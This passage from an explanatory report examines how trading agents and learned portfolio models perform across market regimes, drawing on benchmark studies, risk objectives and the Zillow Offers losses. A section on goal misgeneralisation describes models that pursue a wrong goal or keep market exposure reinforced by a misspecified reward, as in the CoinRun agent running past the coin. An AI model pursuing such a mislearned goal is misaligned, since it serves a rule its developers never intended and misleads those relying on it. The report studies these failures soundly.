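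Wang then tested each rule separately, using only GPT-5.6 Luna with two random seeds in each period, which gives six pairs per rule. The table shows the average change from the standard prompt, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of the change in return came from holding different stocks.

| Rule added to the prompt | Return | Share in stocks | Worst drawdown | Stock choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
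| All four risk rules | −7.5 | −28.1 | −8.0 | −3.4 |
| At most 25% per stock | −8.1 | −7.6 | −3.0 | −5.2 |
| 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets | −5.6 | −30.3 | −9.4 | −1.1 |
| 8% stop-loss | −4.9 | −10.4 | −5.0 | −5.8 |
| Prefer stocks above their 200-day average | −0.4 | −3.8 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Always 30% cash | −4.2 | −36.7 | −12.7 | −1.5 |
| Always 50% cash | +0.1 | −49.6 | −18.4 | −0.5 |

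The agent followed the cash rules reliably. Both permanent cash floors reduced its share in stocks and its drawdown in all six pairs. The 30% floor lowered its share in stocks by 36.7 points, more than a 30% minimum alone could have, so the agent kept more cash than the prompt required.

The cash floors and risk rules helped in the 2022 bear market and hurt in 2020, when prices rebounded well above their starting point. The 50% cash floor gained 24.3 points in 2022 and lost 24.8 in 2020, the 30% floor gained 11.9 and lost 21.4, and the four risk rules together gained 12.6 and lost 25.5. The four rules therefore offered no visible advantage over holding cash.

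No rule measurably changed the return over the three periods, and none improved the choice of stocks. But six pairs are too few to rule out large effects, and they cover only three market episodes because the two seeds share the same market history. The interval for the 50% floor's effect on return runs from −19.5 to +16.8 points. The pilot and the later test gave opposite signs for the same four rules, +7.3 and −7.5. The pilot used other models as well, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal is a good reason not to recommend any of these rules for their returns.

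The drawdown results are more dependable because they follow almost mechanically from holding less stock. An operator could get the same effect by scaling down the agent's orders in software, even if the model did not follow its prompt. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, checked seven released agent codebases and found no stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the language model.

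### Training on tail losses

Developers can also build the limit into training, with an adaptive objective that penalises losses. A tail-risk objective discourages large losses from any source, whereas AlphaZeroBeta's correlation penalty directly discouraged market exposure.

The most common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 95% level, it is the average loss on the worst 5% of days, or the worst five days out of 100. If the market lost an average of 3% on those days, a portfolio whose returns came only from market exposure would lose 1.5% at a beta of 0.5 and 4.5% at a beta of 1.5. Minimising CVaR therefore pushes a model towards low beta. If the model can hold cash, it may end up holding little else, so the developer has to reward returns too or require the model to stay invested.

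In *Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation*, Hwang and Zohren (2026) train a network that divides all its capital among 40 or 50 large US shares and cannot short. Training splits the data into short sequences and minimises the average of the worst losses within each. They tested the network on data from 2020–2024. They also trained a version to maximise average return instead.

| Method | Sharpe ratio, 40 shares | Drawdown | Sharpe ratio, 50 shares | Drawdown |
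|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CVaR | 0.67 | 36% | 0.77 | 33% |
| Network trained on average return | 0.57 | 37% | 0.59 | 36% |
| Equal weighting | 0.58 | 37% | 0.60 | 36% |
| Minimum variance | 0.41 | 27% | 0.39 | 27% |

Training on tail losses raised the Sharpe ratio in both tests but did little to reduce the drawdown, especially with 40 shares. The network could not move into cash. Its objective also scores short sequences separately, and a drawdown can build up over many of them. For example, ten months of 2% losses compound to an 18% fall, even though no single month is terrible.

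The network trained on average return had almost the same results as equal weighting, with final wealth within half a percent. Training probably left its weights close to where they started. If so, the comparison mostly shows that the CVaR network beat equal weighting in one five-year period. It is weaker evidence of how tail-loss training compares with a network that has learned to seek higher returns.

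Exponential utility is an alternative that takes the whole distribution of returns into account but gives large losses extra weight. For a return R and a risk setting b, the score is

(1/b) × log(average of exp(b × R))

For small values of b, this is approximately the average return plus b/2 times the variance, so a negative b penalises risk. Suppose a portfolio gains 30% or loses 20% with equal odds. Its average return is 5%, but at b = −2 its score is −1.0%. Halving the position lowers the average return to 2.5% and raises the score to +1.0%. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, this objective therefore limits leverage.

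Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Beyond Expectation* on ten large US shares and a proxy for the rest of the market. The model could short and borrow. They trained it on data from 2013–2019, chose the setting using 2020, and tested it on 2021–2023.

| Training objective | Return, 2021–2023 | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| b = −0.10 | +46% | 25% |
| b = −0.05 | +24% | 13% |
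| b = −0.01 (chosen on 2020 data) | +22% | 23% |
| b = 0, average return only | −90% | 130% |
| b = +0.01, risk-seeking | −85% | 213% |
| CVaR with a different algorithm | +47% | 19% |

All three risk-averse settings made money, while the model trained on average return alone lost nearly everything. Some drawdowns exceed 100% because they are again sums of uncompounded returns. The chosen setting still trailed the S&P 500, which rose about 27% before dividends over those years. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that the CVaR method did better on both measures, but they present their own method as simpler and easier to adjust.

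The drawdown was larger at b = −0.10 than at either of the milder settings, so greater caution did not steadily reduce it. The model with b = −0.10 has a reported Sharpe ratio of −0.86 for the test period, which conflicts with its 46% gain. The ratio uses a risk-free rate of zero, and a portfolio that gained 46% must have had a positive average return, so its ratio must also be positive.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues attribute the collapse at b = 0 to highly leveraged positions that failed outside the training years. A cap on total positions would also have limited those losses, whatever objective the model was trained on.

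## Why results from one market regime do not carry over

The model that Jonnalagadda and colleagues trained on average return alone lost nearly everything when tested outside its training years. Many tests don't include a market different enough to reveal such a problem. In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) ran language-model portfolio agents through a year in which a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 27% and never fell more than 8.9% from its peak. They are more open than most about what such a year can't test.

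### One rising year

CLQT tested five models over 26 fortnightly rounds, from June 2025 to June 2026. Each agent started with $1 million of simulated money invested in 14 large US companies and could switch into 58 others, without borrowing or short selling. In every round it gathered and analysed data, chose its holdings, traded and reviewed the result. The software blocked access to information dated after each decision and charged trading costs.

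Each model ran in two setups. In the committee setup, six agents had fixed roles, such as analyst and risk officer. In the solo setup, one agent had all the tools and planned its own work. The table shows the nine combinations of model and setup that completed the year. Qu and Chen's Sharpe ratios use a risk-free rate of zero, so dividing the return by the Sharpe ratio gives a rough estimate of volatility.

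| Model and setup | Return | Sharpe ratio | Approximate volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, committee | 28.6% | 2.99 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, committee | 24.8% | 2.31 | 10.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, committee | 23.4% | 3.21 | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, committee | 22.5% | 2.62 | 8.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, solo | 22.5% | 1.92 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, solo | 22.2% | 1.76 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, solo | 21.5% | 1.67 | 12.9% |
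| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, solo | 15.5% | 1.75 | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, solo | 12.6% | 1.20 | 10.5% |
| S&P 500 fund | 27% | 2.29 | 11.9% |

Qu and Chen conclude that the setups with the best raw returns took the most risk, which raises returns in a rising market and would deepen losses in a falling one. The reasoning is sound, since each extra 0.1 of beta adds 2.7 percentage points of return in a market that gains 27%. But in their own figures, the correlation between return and volatility across the nine setups is about zero. DeepSeek's committee earned the most with below-average volatility, while DeepSeek's solo agent had the highest volatility and ranked seventh by return. Their extreme example is Qwen3's committee, with a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, but it completed only 5 of the 26 rounds, so its result looks more like an effect of the incomplete record than of reckless trading.

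CLQT doesn't report betas, but the volatilities imply a maximum beta of about 1.1 for the most volatile setup and below one for most of the others. The benchmark therefore doesn't support the high-beta claim either.

Removing parts of the system gave a better demonstration of the regime's influence. Qu and Chen stripped the news, economic data, memory, reflection step and portfolio optimiser from Gemini's committee. The stripped version returned 27.3% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.52, against 2.26 for the full version. Repeated runs of one setup typically differed by about 0.42, so the two versions are indistinguishable. News and memory may be useless to a trading agent, or, as Qu and Chen prefer to explain it, these parts may matter most when the market turns. Only four or five of the 26 rounds fell in stressed conditions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

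The paper also describes the agents as prudent because the full version's worst drawdown was 4.1%, less than half the index's. But the agents' drawdowns appear to come from portfolio values recorded once a fortnight, which can easily miss the bottom of a fall. If the index's figure uses daily prices, the comparison favors the agents.

To address this, Qu and Chen score the decision process as well as the return. For example, they measure whether an agent's trades follow from its stated analysis and whether it trades more when volatility rises. They expect these scores to hold up better across regimes than returns do, which is plausible but untested because their data cover only one regime. In a separate 18-day live test with newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash's committee ranked in the middle on the process scores after nine days and last after fourteen.

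### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. A model is reliable only where the two are alike. If days come in several types, then

average error in use = Σ (share of days of each type) × (error on that type)

Suppose a model's typical forecast error is 1% on calm days and 3% on stressed ones. If 95% of the training days were calm, its average error in training is 1.1%. In a year when half the days are stressed, the average rises to 2%, although the model and its accuracy on each type of day have not changed. A developer could have predicted this rise from the training results. If the training data had contained no stressed days, the developer could not have learned the 3% figure from it.

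A change in the relationship between inputs and returns is worse, because the model's errors then also grow on days that look familiar. An allocator trained on the 2000s and 2010s would have learned that government bonds often rise when shares fall, but in 2022 US shares and bonds both lost more than 10%. Zhu and Cai also list more mundane shifts, such as a changed fee, a delisted share or a data supplier that stops publishing.

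### About five regimes in ten years

Ten years of daily prices give about 2,520 observations, which sounds like plenty. But today's regime is nearly always yesterday's as well. Suppose the market switches between two regimes that each last two years on average, or about 500 trading days. The chance of a switch on any day is then 0.002, and the correlation between one day's regime and the next day's is

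ρ = 1 − 2 × 0.002 = 0.996

For estimating how often each regime occurs, the number of independent observations is approximately

2,520 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) = 2,520 × 0.004 / 1.996 ≈ 5

Using hourly prices would multiply the 2,520 daily prices by about seven, but neighbouring hours are even more alike than neighbouring days, so the answer stays at five. Adding more shares doesn't help much, because they all go through the same regimes.

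With five independent observations in a decade, the share of time the market spends in one regime has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. A strategy that earns 10% a year in one regime and loses 10% in the other has a long-run average of zero if the two regimes are equally common. In a decade with 70% of its days in the favourable regime, the same strategy averages 4% a year. This uncertainty adds to the ordinary noise that already makes a modest alpha take decades to detect.

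Crises are rarer still. If severe declines begin at random, once every seven years on average, none begins in about 65% of three-year windows (e^(−3/7) ≈ 0.65), the length used to train AlphaZeroBeta. Even for ten-year windows, the figure is 24%.

Walk-forward tests show how a model performs under regular retraining, but only in the regimes present in the data. Belyakov's 22 test windows for AlphaZeroBeta cover 11 years, and dividing those years into more windows would not add regimes. If a developer adjusts the model after each disappointing run, the later windows are no longer out-of-sample because their results have influenced the design.

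Testing on chosen stress periods deliberately includes rare conditions, but each period is a single event, and different periods can produce opposite results. Wang's instruction to keep half the portfolio in cash, for example, helped in 2022 and hurt about as much in 2020. Zhu and Cai warn that training on altered versions of past crises can create false comfort if the scenarios omit the break that eventually occurs.

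A simulator can generate any number of crises, but they all follow its assumptions. One fitted to ten years of prices reflects the few regimes in that period, as does any regime detector fitted to the same data. Running 10,000 simulated decades then shows very precisely how a model performs in the simulator, but not how it would perform in a real market. A reinforcement-learning model may also exploit shortcuts that don't exist in real markets. Zhu and Cai's examples include trading at a price that was no longer available when the model made its decision.

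### One strategy on three samples

Resampling historical data is still useful because it can show how fragile a result is. Luxembourg School of Business' *Crash-testing AI portfolio strategies* summarises a 2025 study by Penayo, Pribicevic and Novak of 111 Nasdaq-listed stocks. One strategy forecasts each stock's return with Prophet, a forecasting tool from Meta, and its volatility with a standard statistical model, then picks the portfolio with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. A simpler version uses historical estimates instead of forecasts.

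The base case uses data from 2000 to 2019. One variation extends the data back to 1995, and another changes the training windows and how missing prices are handled. The table shows annual returns, which for the simpler version are calculated from its reported total return, assuming 20 years as in the other figures.

| Strategy | Base case | Variation 1 | Variation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned forecasts | 19.9% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
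| Historical estimates | not given | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| Equal weighting | 17.0% | not given | not given |

In the base case, the learned strategy turned 10,000 into 378,467, while equal weighting reached 229,512. In both variations, the learned strategy did worse than the version with no learned forecasts. Anyone who saw only the base case would probably have chosen the learned strategy.

The variations show that reasonable choices about the sample can reverse the ranking, but they change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of a new regime. The learned strategy was the most volatile in every version, so some of its base-case lead may have come from extra market exposure, though the summary gives no betas. All the returns look inflated. The Nasdaq Composite rose only about 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, so a 17% return from equal weighting suggests a list made up mostly of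 companies that survived and prospered.

### Rewarded exposure and broken patterns

A model can fail in a new regime because its objective rewarded market exposure, or because it learned a pattern that later stopped holding. Both failures can produce the same returns. For example, either model's portfolio could gain 12% in a year when the market gains 15%, then lose 12% the next year when the market loses 15%.

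Suppose two portfolios each gain 12% one year and lose 12% the next. The first has a beta of 0.8 and an alpha of zero in both years, so it gained when the market rose and lost when the market fell. Its developer rewarded past profit, which came mostly from the market, so the model learned to hold market exposure and kept it. The equity transformer that Pollok and Robik trained on share-index futures is close to this case. The second portfolio has a beta of zero in both years. It made 12% from a pattern, perhaps that recent winners keep winning, and lost 12% when the pattern reversed. The annual returns alone can't distinguish these explanations, but regressing each year's daily returns on the market's can. The regressions would show a steady beta for the first portfolio and an alpha that changes from positive to negative for the second.

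Market exposure and broken patterns need different remedies. Retraining the exposed portfolio on another rising decade would produce much the same portfolio, while a penalty on market correlation would change it. That penalty would not protect against the failure of a pattern that was never correlated with the market. For that, the developer needs a reason to think the pattern will last, or a way to notice quickly when it ends.

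Many patterns that predict returns weaken over time. Zhu and Cai cite a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff in which the returns from such predictors fell after the end of the original sample, and fell further after publication. This suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck, and that investors weakened them by trading on them once they were published. Zhu and Cai also describe newer evidence that GPT's readings of news headlines predicted share prices less well as the technology spread.

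### How far the comparison with goal misgeneralisation goes

In reinforcement learning, goal misgeneralisation means that a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as reaching the coin in training, so the data did not favour the intended rule.

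A trading model's training data can fit more than one rule equally well. Suppose bank shares were the cheapest shares throughout the training years. "Buy cheap companies" and "buy banks" would then have earned identical profits. If banks later become expensive, a model that learned to buy banks will keep buying them, though it may still time its orders well and keep trading costs low.

Most broken market patterns fit the comparison with CoinRun less well. The coin in CoinRun still gives a reward wherever it is, so an agent that had learned to seek it would have succeeded. When a market pattern disappears, the model may have had no better rule to learn from the same data. A forecaster also loses its skill when its forecasts stop working, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skill.

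The fix that worked in CoinRun is also harder to apply to markets. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but nobody can rerun the 2010s with a falling market. And a profitable pattern often shrinks because many traders are chasing it, whereas the coin's position doesn't depend on how many agents chase it.

Market exposure learned from past profit is a different problem from the failure in CoinRun, where the reward was correct. Here the reward itself reinforced the exposure, which researchers would call a misspecified reward.

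### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, faced a regime change in the housing market. Its Zillow Offers business bought, repaired and resold homes. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports a median error for the company's pricing model, the Zestimate, of 2.65% for homes already listed for sale and 7.26% for others. In February 2021, Zillow began using Zestimates as initial offers in some markets. This removed a human pricing expert from the process, according to an order in the Western District of Washington case *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022).

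A company that resells homes needs to predict their price months ahead as well as estimate it today. The average home Zillow sold in 2021 went for about $380,000. If Zillow pays a price that assumes 6% growth before resale, and the growth is 1%, it receives about $19,000 less than planned. That is roughly equal to the 5% gross margin of its homes business in 2020. This can happen while prices are still rising. US house prices kept rising in the second half of 2021, but more slowly than in the spring.

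The business also grew quickly, from 5,337 homes sold in 2020 to 15,436 in 2021, so the same pricing error per home cost far more in total late in the boom than a year earlier. The hedge funds whose net exposure drifted up with the market had a similar problem.

In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, and it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter. According to the annual report, write-downs for the whole year were $407.9 million, and the homes division lost $881.5 million before tax.

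Zillow Group said its fourth-quarter losses on homes were smaller than expected. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors in February 2022 that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected (RISMedia, 2022). Zillow had therefore been too optimistic when it bought the homes and too pessimistic when it valued them a few months later, which fits Barton's original explanation that house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

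Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers. Their complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), alleges that the managers overrode the model after deciding it priced homes too low for Zillow to meet its buying targets. The Western District of Washington's order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024) describes the alleged scheme, called Project Ketchup, in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. On a $380,000 home, the alleged maximum increase would be about $27,000, more than the whole 2020 margin. The order doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

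The two accounts are compatible. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the court documents allege that by June 2021 the algorithms were underestimating how fast prices were rising. A model trained on slower growth would make that error. If managers then added several percent to its offers just before growth slowed, the offers would have gone from too low to too high. Zillow's goal of buying 5,000 homes a month would have made this worse, because it encouraged buying more homes regardless of how prices moved. These overlays raised the company's exposure, whereas a risk overlay would reduce it.

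The courts have not decided between the explanations. In 2022, a judge let most of the case continue, partly because Zillow's statements about its algorithms could have misled investors if people were overriding the algorithms (Shearman & Sterling, *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*). A trial was due in September 2027, but in October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the deal, the case will end without a trial to determine how much of the loss came from the model and how much from the people who raised its offers.
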